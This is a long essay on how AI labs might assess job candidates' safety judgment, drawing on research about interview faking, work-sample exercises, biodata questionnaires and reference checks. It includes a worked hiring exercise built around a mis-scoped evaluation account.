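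Roth, Klehe and Willhardt (2021), in *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire*, recorded practice interviews with 182 students, who afterwards reported how much they had faked. A trained rater who didn't know what the students had reported watched the videos and noted whenever an answer seemed plausible or a student had trouble expressing it, such as by repeating phrases or breaking off. Students who faked more gave slightly less plausible answers (a correlation of -0.15) and had more trouble expressing them (0.25). Eye contact, smiling, nodding and hand gestures were unrelated to faking.

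Hesitant speech is, if anything, a sign of faking, so an interviewer who rewards it as authentic may be favoring the wrong people. But rejecting everyone who hesitates would be just as unwise. If both measures followed a bell curve, a candidate in the more hesitant half would have about a 58% chance of being in the half who faked more. Judging plausibility is even less reliable. A candidate in the less plausible half would have about a 55% chance of being in the half who faked more, and when a second rater coded some of the interviews, the two raters agreed exactly on only 59% of the answers.

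The interviewers in this study gave lower scores to implausible answers without being told to. This reduced the fakers' scores, but students who faked more still scored slightly higher overall (0.17).

In Law and colleagues' study, students who reported more faking also reported more anxiety about their performance, so nervous candidates may be a little more likely to fake. But plenty of honest people are nervous when a job worth hundreds of thousands of dollars depends on an hour-long interview. Powell, the researcher quoted by the University of Guelph, advises employers not to write off anxious candidates and to attend to what people say instead of their expressions or posture.

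Candidates can also sound polished for many innocent reasons. Applicants who take Anthropic's advice to practise with Claude will sound rehearsed. Someone interviewing in a second language may prepare key sentences word for word. An engineer who really stopped a launch has probably told the story several times, to colleagues and at other interviews.

Rejecting polished answers might still work if fakers were much more polished than everyone else, but only until coaches adapted. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are faking, and 70% of the fakers and half of the honest candidates sound rehearsed. If the lab rejects everyone who sounds rehearsed, it loses 40 honest candidates and 14 fakers, and the share of fakers among those left falls from 20% to 13%. If coaches then teach the fakers to pause and to start their answers in the wrong place, so that only 30% of them sound rehearsed, the lab still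 loses 40 honest candidates but rejects only six fakers. The share of fakers among those left is then 26%, higher than if the lab had ignored polish.

### Answers written or prompted by AI

Candidates can use AI to practise at home, write their application, or supply answers during the interview. Interviewers cannot detect the practice, because the candidate is speaking from memory.

Live help is sometimes easy to spot. Fortune (2024) reported that a candidate had tried to use Claude during an interview with Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, who said it was "way too obvious". However, employers only know about the people they catch. *Study shows pitfalls of using AI to cheat in job interview exams* describes an experiment by interviewing.io in which candidates secretly used ChatGPT in coding interviews and no interviewer caught them. Of those who got questions taken word for word from a popular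 practice site, 73% passed.

In a values interview, unlike in a coding test, a pause before each answer might look suspicious, but it might also look like thought, which the interviewer hopes to see. Holding the interview in person is simpler than training interviewers to watch people's eyes on a screen.

For written applications, the closest recent research is on online surveys. People recognise AI-written text only slightly better than chance, according to a study cited in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), and results for automatic detectors are mixed. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared genuine responses to three surveys with responses that several models produced in various ways. Existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance when an AI agent imitated a whole person across the survey.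 Combining several traces of the agents' behavior worked considerably better, though targeted prompting could remove individual traces.

A job applicant can give a chatbot their CV and writing samples, which is much like giving it a person to imitate. Anthropic also lets applicants polish their own first draft with Claude, so it would need to know whether Claude reworded a true story or made the story up, which a detector can't show.

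### Automated lie detection

A lab could instead have software look for signs of lying in a transcript. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on such systems and estimated their average accuracy at 74%, where guessing would give 50%. Large language models have not raised that average. Coding statements by hand is about 70% accurate, so Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75% under current research methods.

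Accuracy in a job interview would probably be lower. The estimate for laboratory and other offline experiments was 62%, with wide uncertainty. Systems also generally did worse on data from a source they had not learned from. About 42% of the studies used fake reviews. Most of the studies looked at outright fabrication, while candidates tend to mix exaggeration with truth. In a study of interviews described in *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, transcript analysis based on 14 signs of honesty was right at most 63% of the time, and its developers said it was not ready for employers to use.

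With 200 liars among 1,000 applicants, a system that was right 74% of the time would flag about 149 liars and 205 honest people, so 42% of those flagged would be liars. At 62% accuracy, 29% would be. Both figures are better than an interviewer's 21%, but most of the people flagged would still be honest.

These systems may find it especially hard to tell whether an opinion is sincere. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes earlier work in which accuracy was nearly 80% for testimony in real trials but only slightly above chance for opinions about friends. The 80% figure is itself doubtful, since researchers often label trial testimony as true or false based on the court's decision. When Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel about losing their stock, their answers are much closer to opinions than to testimony.

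## Watching candidates do safety-relevant work

An employer that can't tell whether candidates mean what they say can give them some work and watch what they do. This is an especially good way to test whether they notice hazards. An interviewer who asks about a hazard has already pointed it out, but a lab can leave one in a pile of documents and see who finds it.

### Signs and samples

The psychologists Wernimont and Campbell argued in 1968 that employers relied too much on tests as *signs* and too little on tests as *samples*. A high conscientiousness score on a personality questionnaire is a sign because the employer has to infer from it that the person will check their work. An employer can get a sample by giving the person a report with ten mistakes and counting how many they find. Wernimont and Campbell reasoned that past performance is the best guide to future performance. According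 to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), they recommended searching an applicant's work history for examples of the behavior the job requires, and using a work sample or simulation if there are none. Few applicants to an AI lab will have reviewed a dangerous test before, so a lab would often need a simulation.

Employers use three main methods of this kind. In a *work sample*, the candidate performs part of the job, or a close simulation of it, and assessors score the result. In an *assessment center*, candidates do a set of exercises, such as a group discussion, a presentation and a meeting with an actor, and several assessors score each candidate on qualities such as planning. In a *situational judgment test*, the candidate reads about a situation and picks one of several listed responses. This test is the furthest of the three from real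 behavior.

Sackett and colleagues give these averages in their 2023 paper:

| Method | Average validity | One in ten falls below | What the scores predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | Supervisors' ratings and objective measures of job performance |
| Assessment center | 0.33 (revised from 0.29) | 0.17 (before the revision) | Overall job performance, mostly of managers |
| Situational judgment test | 0.26 | 0.11 or 0.13, depending on the type of question | Overall job performance |

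The figure for assessment centers rose because ratings of managers' performance were less reliable than Sackett and colleagues had assumed, so it needed a larger correction. The figure for work samples fell from 0.54 after Roth and colleagues published *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (2005), which reexamined the earlier research, including whether the tests really were work samples.

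None of these methods matches the validity of structured interviews, which is 0.42. Work samples have a validity of 0.33, so a candidate who scores in the top half on one has about a 61% chance of being in the top half on the job, compared with 64% for a structured interview. A lab therefore shouldn't expect an exercise to pick better employees overall than an interview would, but it might still use one to learn something it can't learn from an interview.

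The studies behind these averages also provide little evidence about safety. Many researchers did not record what "overall performance" included. *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) found that assessment centers were best at predicting ratings of a person's potential, which is very different from catching a fault in a test plan. In *Transparency of Assessment Centers* (Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues), the correlation between assessment center scores and supervisors' reports of employees' voluntary helpfulness was below 0.1.

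That last result suggests that such exercises mainly measure ability. So a lab can reasonably hope to measure noticing, estimating and choosing this way, but should expect to learn much less about whether someone would carry out the response they chose.

A lab that has already collected critical incidents could also run a very cheap test by asking candidates to judge how well the person in each incident behaved. Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests*, found a validity of 0.20 for tests of this type, though most of the studies were low-stakes laboratory studies.

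### Coaching and practice

Coaching can raise scores on a situational judgment test about as much as it raises interview scores. Lievens, Buyse and colleagues (2012) estimated the gain at about half a standard deviation in a real selection process, in *The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection*.

The coaching need not be expensive. Stemig, Sackett and Lievens, in *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity*, surveyed 1,085 people who had taken a test on dealing with patients as part of the Belgian medical school entrance exam. Those who had attended free information sessions at universities scored 0.51 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, and those who had done the sample questions in the official brochure scored 0.39 higher. Applicants with paid tutors scored 0.19 lower than those without, possibly because some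 tutors were not competent. The free sessions attracted more people with good school records and educated parents, so a lab that offers free practice can't assume that everyone will benefit equally.

Coaching did not seem to make the test much worse at predicting grades. Among 154 applicants who later took communication courses, test scores correlated with grades at 0.17, or 0.15 once the researchers controlled for coaching. But applicants had to identify the best response, so the test measured what they knew rather than what they would do.

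Exercises seem harder to coach for than interviews, at least when coaching means explaining what the assessors want. *The Transparent Assessment Centre* (Kolk, Born and van der Flier, 2003) compared 297 real job applicants who knew which qualities the assessors were scoring with 393 who did not, and found about the same average ratings in both groups. Ingold and colleagues also found no difference in a simulated assessment center with 194 people. But in Klehe and colleagues' study of interviews, the same kind of information raised scores by at least half a standard deviation. Candidates who learn that an interview question is about persuasion can describe a time when they persuaded someone, while an exercise requires them to do it in front of the assessors.

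### A worked exercise

The following exercise takes 90 minutes at the lab's office. The candidate plays an engineer who has just joined a team that tests models. At 3:30 p.m. in the scenario, the project manager sends a message: "Tonight's run starts at 5. Please go through the plan and attachments and write me a note saying whether we're ready and what needs changing. The customer expects results at 9 tomorrow."

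The instructions never mention safety. The run will test whether a model can do 400 office tasks, such as tidying up customer records, while it works unattended overnight. The candidate gets the plan, the task list, a list of accounts and what each can access, the log of a short trial run, some notes on the trial, and a contact list. These documents contain three things for the candidate to deal with:

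- **A serious flaw.** According to the plan, the model will use an account called eval-07 to work on a copy of the customer database. The access list shows that eval-07 can change the live database. If a task tells the model to delete duplicate records, it will delete real ones. Candidates can find this only by comparing the two documents.
- **A minor flaw.** Twelve of the 400 tasks appear twice in the task list. This would distort the results slightly, and somebody could correct them the next day.
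- **A false alarm.** The log has a warning in capital letters that the model switched off a monitoring program. The notes explain that the task was to switch off a dummy monitor, and the log shows that the real one kept recording.

The contact list names the evaluation lead, who can delay the run, and an access team that can issue a new account within an hour. A sensible candidate would therefore ask the lead to move the run from 5 to about 6. After an hour, the project manager sends every candidate the same message: "Can I tell everyone we're on for 5?"

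Two assessors score each note separately, without knowing who wrote it. One should be an engineer who runs such tests and the other a trained assessor. Sackett and colleagues cite evidence that assessment centers predict performance better when psychologists and managers score them together.

Here is the scoring sheet, with the results of two invented candidates:

| What the assessors score | Points | Ana | Ben |
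|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the serious flaw | 8 for seeing that eval-07 can change the live database; 3 for asking someone to check the account without saying why | 0 | 8 |
| Proportionate action on it | 5 for delaying the run until there is a new account; 2 for cancelling the run, or for starting on time and asking for a fix overnight | 0 | 5 |
| Clear escalation | 5 for telling the evaluation lead before 5 p.m. what is wrong, where the evidence is and what has to happen; 2 for telling only the project manager | 0 | 2 |
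| Minor flaw | 2 for reporting it without delaying the run | 2 | 0 |
| False alarm | 4 deducted for delaying or cancelling the run because of it | −4 | 0 |
| Total | Maximum 20 | −2 | 15 |

Ana writes a clear, well-organised page to the evaluation lead. She lists the duplicate tasks and recommends postponing the run for a week to find out why the model disabled its monitoring. She doesn't mention eval-07. Ben sends the project manager three blunt sentences saying that eval-07 opens the live database and that the run can't start until the access team replaces it, which should take an hour. He misses the duplicates and should also have told the lead.

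Ana would probably do better than Ben in an interview. She takes alarming behavior seriously, is willing to delay a launch, and knows whom to tell. Her delay would have kept the model out of the live database for a week, but the account would still have been wrong when the run went ahead. Ben scores higher because he compared the plan with the access list, while Ana reacted to the most frightening line in the log without checking it against the notes.

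After the 90 minutes, an assessor shows the problem with eval-07 to everyone who missed it and asks what they would do. Ana immediately says that she would tell the lead, get a new account and start an hour late. The assessors record this answer separately because they are now asking an ordinary situational question. Her answer shows that she knows how to respond to a hazard once someone points it out.

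An exercise with a single flaw leaves a lot to luck. Suppose a careful engineer finds such flaws 80% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. With one flaw to find, the careful engineer does better only 48% of the time, and the two tie 44% of the time. With three unrelated flaws, the careful engineer does better 75% of the time. A lab should therefore use two or three short exercises if it can, and try them on its own staff first. If its best engineers miss a flaw, the flaw is probably too obscure.

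### What the exercise still misses

The exercise tests whether candidates notice a problem without being prompted, and wanting to impress the assessors doesn't help a candidate who hasn't seen it. Still, no candidate is entirely unprompted, because people who apply to a lab that talks constantly about safety may well suspect a trap. Some will also be better than others at guessing what the assessors want. *A different look at why selection procedures work* (Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues, 2011) suggests that this skill partly explains why assessment centers predict job performance. The false alarm gives some protection, since a suspicious candidate who objects to everything will lose points.

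Candidates also know they are being watched, so the exercise measures maximum performance. Sackett and colleagues describe a similar case from US Army research in the 1980s, where soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer ticked off each step. Most soldiers presumably did their best for those few minutes, and most candidates probably would too.

More importantly, the candidate risks nothing by disagreeing with the project manager. No real customer is waiting, no colleague will be annoyed about losing an evening, and objecting even earns points. The lab could hire an actor to play an angry manager, but the candidate would know that the quarrel ends with the exercise. Ben's score is good evidence that he can spot a bad account, but very weak evidence that he would delay a real launch.

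### Leaks and parallel versions

Once someone describes the exercise online, the next candidate will go straight to the access list. Andrew Draganov and Erin Robertson had this worry about a test they used to hire researchers for a new AI safety team at Arcadia Impact in London. In *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (2026), they offer to share the test privately with other organisations but hesitate to publish it, because applicants elsewhere might then have months to prepare.

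Candidates who reapply cause a similar problem. *Retesting in selection*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies of mental ability tests, found that people's scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation with practice, and by more if they had coaching or took an identical test again. Anthropic lets people reapply after a year, and a candidate who has forgotten most of a plan by then may still remember what was wrong with it.

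A lab can write several versions of the exercise with the same structure. In one, the engineer who is supposed to stop the run in an emergency is on holiday. In another, someone has set the spending limit in the wrong currency. The lab should check that staff find the versions about equally difficult. Some versions should contain no serious flaw, and candidates should get full marks on these for confirming that the run can start. Otherwise candidates will learn that there is always a flaw to find and that the safest strategy is to stop every launch.

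The lab should also compare results across groups of applicants. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, White candidates outscored Black candidates by an average of 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews. Retakes may widen such gaps. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*, by Schleicher, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, found that among people who reapplied for US government jobs, White applicants improved more than Black or Hispanic applicants on several of the tests. The difference was smaller for interviews and exercises than for written tests.

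### Help from AI

A candidate who did this exercise at home could paste the documents into a chatbot and ask what was inconsistent. The chatbot's answer would very likely include eval-07, and the lab would have tested the chatbot rather than the candidate.

Anthropic has had this problem with a take-home test for engineers who make its models run faster. About 1,000 candidates have taken the test, and they may use AI. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how he had to keep redesigning it because Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants within the time limit and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them. He didn't want to ban AI, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because engineers use it at work. He replaced the task with strange programming puzzles that Opus 4.5 could not solve, although they look much less like the job. Hume wrote in January 2026 that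 "realism may be a luxury we no longer have," and models have improved a good deal since.

That solution would not suit a safety exercise, which has to resemble the job because the lab wants to know what people notice in ordinary documents. Supervising candidates in the office without AI is simpler. A lab could add a second exercise in which everyone receives the same AI-written review of a plan. The review would miss the serious flaw and exaggerate the false alarm, so the lab could see who checks it. This test would also be realistic, because engineers increasingly rely on such reviews.

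### Paid trials and candidates' time

Some AI safety organisations already watch people work before hiring them. The *Careers* page of METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, lists take-home tests and an in-person trial of about two days among its possible hiring stages. METR pays for both, subject to visa and other restrictions, and covers travel. It has also used trials for staff who aren't researchers, and its *Technical Recruiter* advertisement told applicants to expect a paid test and an in-person trial. An earlier METR page described a trial of a few weeks.

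A trial of several weeks would reveal more about safety judgment than one of two days, because few people can stay on their best behavior for that long. Dissent also carries some risk in a trial, since a candidate who calls a plan unsafe may annoy a possible future manager with a say in the hiring decision. But few people with a job can take three weeks off for a trial, and some visas don't allow it. A long trial would therefore favor people who are between jobs or can afford to leave one.

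Shorter tests are easier to offer fairly. To hire seven researchers, Draganov and Robertson paid 50 applicants about $200 each, or about $10,000 in total, to spend four hours writing a research proposal. Applicants had to identify a gap in AI safety research and explain how to fill it and how to publicise the results. Draganov and Robertson graded the proposals anonymously. They thought the test and references were the most informative about research ability, and that interviews mainly helped them judge fit. The team was about four months old, so they couldn't yet know how well the test had worked.

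Hume cut Anthropic's test from four hours to two because candidates struggled to find the time, which delayed hiring by weeks. A lab should give a 90-minute exercise only to candidates who have passed an initial screening, and should pay them for it.

### Hiding what the exercise assesses

The exercise works only if the lab doesn't tell candidates that it is looking for an overlooked hazard. However, in a survey cited by Ingold and colleagues, 43% of assessment centers told candidates which qualities they were scoring, up from 29% about a decade earlier.

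There is only weak evidence on whether telling candidates which qualities are being assessed makes an assessment center less useful. In Ingold and colleagues' study, scores correlated with supervisors' ratings of task performance at 0.24 when candidates did not know the qualities and 0.08 when they did. The study found this difference just statistically significant, but with around 90 people in each group, a gap that size could easily arise by chance. Candidates who knew the qualities did not feel they had a better chance to show what they could do, so secrecy may bother candidates less than one would expect.

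Sackett made the best argument for openness in 1987, when he asked whether employers would object if he coached candidates for 30 minutes before an assessment center. He argued that if half an hour of coaching can remove a difference between candidates, it was never a real difference in the quality the employer wanted to measure. This is persuasive for a skill such as planning, but not for noticing hazards unprompted. Candidates who are told that the documents contain a hazard will search for it, but at work nobody will tell them when to search.

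A lab can withhold this information without lying. It could tell candidates that it will score the quality of their review, including anything important they raise without being asked. It should not claim that the exercise is about budgeting, or let anyone believe that a real customer's data is at risk. Afterwards it can explain that the exercise partly tested whether candidates would notice a hazard, without saying what the hazard was.

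## Checking what candidates have done before

Candidates lose nothing by objecting to a plan in a 90-minute exercise. To find out whether a candidate will make a real sacrifice for safety, a lab has to look at what they did before they applied.

### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Spence (1973) worked out what employers can learn from signals, his term for things applicants choose to do, such as getting a degree. Signals distinguish good applicants from the rest only if they cost the good ones less, counting time and discomfort as well as money.

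His example has two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the others y/2, perhaps because the less productive workers find studying harder. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else.

- A less productive worker who gets the education earns 1 more and pays y\* for it, which isn't worthwhile if y\* is above 1.
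- A more productive worker also earns 1 more but pays only y\*/2, which is worthwhile if y\* is below 2.

If the employer sets y\* between 1 and 2, only the productive workers get the education, so the employer can rely on it to identify them. If education cost everyone the same, both kinds of worker would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

A candidate gives up almost nothing by telling an interviewer that they would accept losing their stock. Someone who doesn't mean it may feel uncomfortable about lying, which is a cost in Spence's sense, but that discomfort deters only people with scruples.

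Past acts can meet Spence's condition. Suppose two engineers could each delay a launch but would lose a $30,000 bonus for doing so. One is afraid that the product will hurt people, so delaying it would bring her some relief. The other isn't worried and would get no relief. The first engineer loses less overall by delaying, so people like her will do it more often.

The sacrifice also has to exceed what an insincere person could gain from it, and at an AI lab that gain can be very large. Someone with no interest in safety might resign in protest from a $150,000 job if that helped them get a $400,000 one. An act is therefore better evidence if the candidate did it when a reward seemed unlikely. The lab should also consider the candidate's circumstances. An engineer with millions in stock can resign more easily than one whose American work visa gives them about 60 days to find another employer.

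### Acts with more than one explanation

Even an act that really cost something can have little to do with safety.

| Past act | What it may have cost | Another explanation | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting one's own error | Embarrassment, a worse review | Somebody else was about to find it | Who else knew at the time |
| Delaying a launch | A bonus, the manager's goodwill | The product was late anyway | Whether everything else was ready |
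| Publishing a result against one's own interest | Funding, standing with colleagues | The surprising result made a better paper | What the candidate had predicted beforehand |
| Refusing work | A promotion | The work was dull | What reason they gave, and to whom |
| Resigning | Pay, stock | They had a better offer or were about to lose the job | Whether they raised the concern before leaving |

These acts are also better evidence of willingness to act than of sound judgment, since people sometimes give up a bonus to stop a harmless launch. The lab should ask what the candidate knew at the time and judge the decision on that, because a lucky guess can look like good judgment if the launch later went badly.

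### Biographical questionnaires

A lab can give every applicant a written questionnaire about past conduct, a method psychologists call *biographical data*, or biodata. For example, the lab might ask how often in the past year the applicant reported a fault in their own work and offer five answers to choose from.

How well these questionnaires work depends on how they are scored. Some employers use empirical scoring, which rates each answer by how well the existing employees who chose it perform. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, empirically scored questionnaires have an average validity of 0.38, close to the 0.42 for structured interviews, and only one in ten of these questionnaires falls below 0.26. When experts decide which answers are good, the average is 0.22.

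A lab interested in safety judgment would probably have to start with scoring by experts, because empirical scoring requires answers from many employees whose conduct the employer has already measured. If the lab used ordinary performance ratings as that measure, the scoring might reward answers such as "I have never delayed a project", even though good safety judgment sometimes requires a delay.

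Years of experience barely predict job performance, with a validity of 0.07. A candidate in the more experienced half of applicants has about a 52% chance of performing in the better half. What people did in those years matters more, but Sackett and colleagues could not tell whether biographical questionnaires work as well for applicants with little relevant experience.

*Dimensions of biodata items and their relationships to item validity* examined 160 questions answered by 528 clerical workers. The more valid questions tended to ask what other people thought of the respondent and, to a lesser degree, to be verifiable and relevant to the job. But relevance may also make a question easier to fake, since applicants can presumably see what the employer wants to hear. In *Potential Versus Actual Faking of a Biodata Form*, real applicants seemed to fake only three questions, which were less objective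 and verifiable than the others but more relevant to the job.

"How would your last manager describe the way you report mistakes?" is a promising question by these standards. It is relevant, it concerns somebody else's opinion, and the lab can phone the manager to check the answer.

### Asking for names, dates and details

Applicants give themselves lower scores when they have to support their answers. *Tell Me Some More* (Levashina, Morgeson and Campion, 2012) tested this on 16,304 applicants for entry-level professional jobs with the US government. Each applicant got one of four extra questions at random, and about half had to add supporting details. The rest of the questionnaire had similar requests. For example, applicants who said they had read about other cultures had to list the cultures and the reading.

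Having to give details lowered applicants' scores by 0.27 standard deviations on questions whose answers nobody could verify, such as how often others relied on their guidance in stressful situations. It lowered scores by only 0.09 standard deviations on verifiable questions, such as how many times they had helped a new colleague settle in. Scores on the verifiable questions were already 0.43 standard deviations lower, perhaps because applicants exaggerated less. But the verifiable questions may simply have been about rarer behavior.

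Lower scores are not necessarily more accurate. Some applicants may have forgotten the details or chosen a lower answer to avoid writing them out. The researchers had no data on later performance, and an earlier study of students found that asking for details made no practical difference to validity.

This result seems to conflict with Levashina and Campion's practice interviews, in which follow-up questions increased faking. Timing may explain the difference. Applicants filling out a form can see before they choose an answer that they will have to support it, but an interviewee who gets a follow-up question has already made the claim and has to defend it.

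Warnings may also work better on a form than in an interview. Medical Xpress' *In the job hunt, people do lie, but honesty pays off* (2010) describes a study of 200 applicants for bus operator jobs, who took a biographical test that partly covered safety. Half of them received a warning that the test would detect misrepresentation, and they scored significantly lower than the rest. An AI lab can give a true warning by telling applicants that it will ask former colleagues about one of the episodes they describe. The form could then ask for the same checkable facts an interviewer would ask for, and for someone who could confirm them.

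### How much references reveal

References predict performance weakly. *Reference Reports* (Pajo, 1996) combined eight studies and found an average validity of 0.15, or 0.32 after corrections. The corrected figure is doubtful because the studies seldom reported the amount of range restriction, so Pajo had to assume a value. *Content of Qualitative Feedback Provided During Structured, Confidential Reference Checks* (Hedricks, Rupayana and colleagues, 2018) cites an average of 0.26 from another meta-analysis and an uncorrected 0.25 from a study of structured phone calls about customer service staff. At validities of 0.15 to 0.26, a candidate with above-average references has a 55% to 58% chance of being above average at work.

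In Pajo's analysis, structuring references only slightly improved how well they predicted ratings of job performance. Highly structured references had a validity of 0.17 for those ratings, and unstructured ones 0.14. The overall gap was wider, at 0.21 and 0.11 before corrections, mostly because structured references were better at predicting how well people did in training.

One problem with references is leniency. Candidates usually choose their own referees, and most can find at least one colleague who will praise them, as The Conversation's *Will checking character references really help you find the best candidate* points out. In an experiment by Pajo, people who liked the person they were rating gave more lenient ratings.

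Promising confidentiality may make referees more candid. Hedricks and colleagues, three of whom work for a company that sells reference checks, analysed 20,000 confidential references. When the form asked how the applicant could improve, 82% of referees wrote something. Some of it was praise, and the common criticisms were mild, such as poor communication, low confidence and working too much. Referees who offer such criticisms may still not volunteer that a candidate ignored a warning.

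Referees also disagree with each other. In an early study that Pajo reviews, 80% of the correlations between referees' ratings of the same applicant were below 0.40. In another, letters by one referee about different students had more in common than letters by different referees about the same student.

Consulting several referees reduces the effect of one person's quirks. Suppose each referee's rating has a validity of 0.20 and any two referees' ratings correlate at 0.3. The average of three ratings would have a validity of about 0.27, and the average of five about 0.30. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the referees share, such as favoring the candidate because they are friends.

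Former supervisors are generally the best referees. In a study of newly hired teachers, former supervisors' ratings had a validity of 0.23, compared with an average of 0.13 across all kinds of referee. But a candidate who once delayed a launch may have done so against their supervisor's wishes, so a lab should also speak to somebody who saw the episode and had no stake in it.

### A reference call about one episode

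Since general ratings are weak evidence, a lab may learn more by using the call to find out what happened on one occasion. The procedure below adapts advice from the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Reference Checking in Federal Hiring* (2005), a guide to ordinary reference checks. We don't know how well calls about a single safety episode predict later conduct.

1. Choose one episode from the interview and write down the claims that somebody could check. Do this for every finalist.
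2. Ask the candidate for permission and for three people who saw what happened, including one who disagreed with them. If the candidate doesn't want their current employer to know they are leaving, respect that.
3. Have the candidate's future manager make the calls, unless that manager has already set their heart on hiring the person. OPM's *Reference Checking*, a guide from the US government's personnel office, recommends at least three calls and allows about 20 minutes for each.
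4. Begin with simple facts and leave sensitive matters until later. Don't reveal the candidate's version.
5. Ask for incidents instead of opinions, and take notes as close to word for word as possible, as the Government of Canada's *Tips for the Reference Checker* advises.
6. Ask who else was there. The candidate didn't choose these people, so they may be franker. Get the candidate's permission before calling them.

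Imagine that a candidate called Dana says she delayed a launch in March because of a faulty test. The caller could ask:

- How did you work with Dana, and what was her job? (A fake referee will struggle to describe it in detail.)
- When was the launch due, and when did it happen?
- Who first noticed the problem, and how do you know?
- What did Dana ask for, and whom did she ask?
- Who disagreed, and what did she do then?
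- What did the delay cost her?
- When has she raised a concern that turned out to be unfounded, or missed a real one?

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board also tells callers to listen for hesitation and voice tremors. People are poor at detecting lies, so it is better to ignore the referee's voice and ask for another example.

The caller should record each claim separately:

| Dana's claim | Former manager | Colleague | Result |
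|---|---|---|---|
| She found the fault | Doesn't know who found it | Saw her find it | Supported |
| She asked for a two-week delay | Says she wanted to cancel the launch | Was not at the meeting | Disputed |
| She held out when the manager objected | Says she was being difficult | Says she held out | Supported |
| The launch was two weeks late | Nine days | About a week | Minor difference |

If the manager had been asked only for an overall rating, his irritation would have counted against Dana. Here it supports her account, because he confirms that she wouldn't back down. He doesn't know who found the fault, but that doesn't contradict her. The difference over dates is trivial, and accounts that match in every detail may mean that the candidate has coached the referees.

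The dispute about what Dana asked for does matter, because cancelling the launch might have been out of proportion. The caller should look for someone else who was at the meeting and ask Dana about the discrepancy, without naming the manager if he spoke in confidence. If nobody can settle it, the caller should record the disagreement, since a compromise between the accounts would be a version that no witness gave. The lab should decide before the first call what kind of discrepancy would rule a candidate out.

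### Episodes that people cannot discuss

Some candidates have signed away the right to talk about what they did. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but his refusal is still good evidence because he expected to lose it at the time. A colleague who was just as worried may have signed because their family needed the money, and then been unable to tell an interviewer why they had left.

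Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would stop using them. Since January 2026, California has barred developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The law doesn't entitle them to tell a prospective employer about those dangers, and ordinary confidentiality agreements still cover unreleased models and test results.

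An interviewer should first ask whether any agreement limits what the candidate can discuss. The candidate may still be able to explain, without naming the product or the flaw, who had the authority to decide, what they asked for and how people reacted. If they can't, the lab should treat the episode as missing information, not as a bad answer. The lab should never encourage a candidate to break an agreement, and it might have doubts about one who is eager to do so.

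Former employers can disclose just as little. According to a 1998 survey cited by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 98% of organizations that gave references would confirm facts such as dates of employment, but only 19% would give reasons for leaving and 8% would discuss inappropriate behavior. Some federal employees also leave with a "clean record" settlement, in which the agency promises to treat them as if nothing had gone wrong. A referee may then know about misconduct but be unable to mention it.

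### Missing and misleading records

Many good candidates will have no dramatic story. If engineers get a chance to hold up work over a serious risk once every two years on average, about 39% of those with one year of experience will have had at least one, compared with 92% of those with five years. A lab that insisted on such a story would largely be selecting for experience, which hardly predicts performance.

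Recent graduates can describe smaller episodes, such as telling a supervisor that an exciting result came from a bug, and a professor can serve as a reference. If there is nothing to check, the lab should leave that part of the record blank and rely more on a work sample.

Public dissenters are much easier to find than quiet ones. When Coxon left Anthropic over safety concerns, reporters wrote about it. An engineer who privately persuades her manager to fix a fault gets no press, though she may have prevented more harm. Often only her colleagues know what she did, so it is worth asking every referee who else spoke up.

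Some candidates may also build a reputation to help them get hired. Spence's model assumes that people look for work too rarely for a reputation to be worth building. This is less true of AI researchers, who can move between a handful of labs and publish their opinions under their own names. A blog post criticising a company the writer has never worked for carries little risk and may attract admirers, so it is weaker evidence of safety judgment than an awkward private message to the writer's own manager.

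### Legal limits

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board advises people who call references to ask only about conduct at work and the requirements of the job, and to avoid candidates' private lives and topics such as race, religion, age and sexual orientation. Questions about how someone handled a faulty test fit within these limits.

Some of the board's advice is out of date. It lists salary history among the facts an employer might verify, but California has banned employers from asking applicants about it since 2018. A US lab that pays an outside firm for a background report generally needs the candidate's written permission, and must give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. Employers in Britain and the European Union must follow data-protection law when collecting information about applicants.

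Referees often worry about being sued. According to Hedricks and colleagues, most US states give them some legal protection when they make factual statements. That is another reason to ask referees what happened instead of what they think of the candidate. Calling people the candidate hasn't approved is riskier, and the candidate can lose their current job if their manager finds out.

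## Making the hiring decision and testing it against later conduct

After these steps, a lab has an interview score, an exercise result and a partly confirmed record for each finalist. It still has to combine them into a hiring decision and later check whether its decisions were good.

### How many hires have sound judgment

Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, showed that the value of a test depends on its validity, the share of applicants the employer hires, and the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who have the quality sought.

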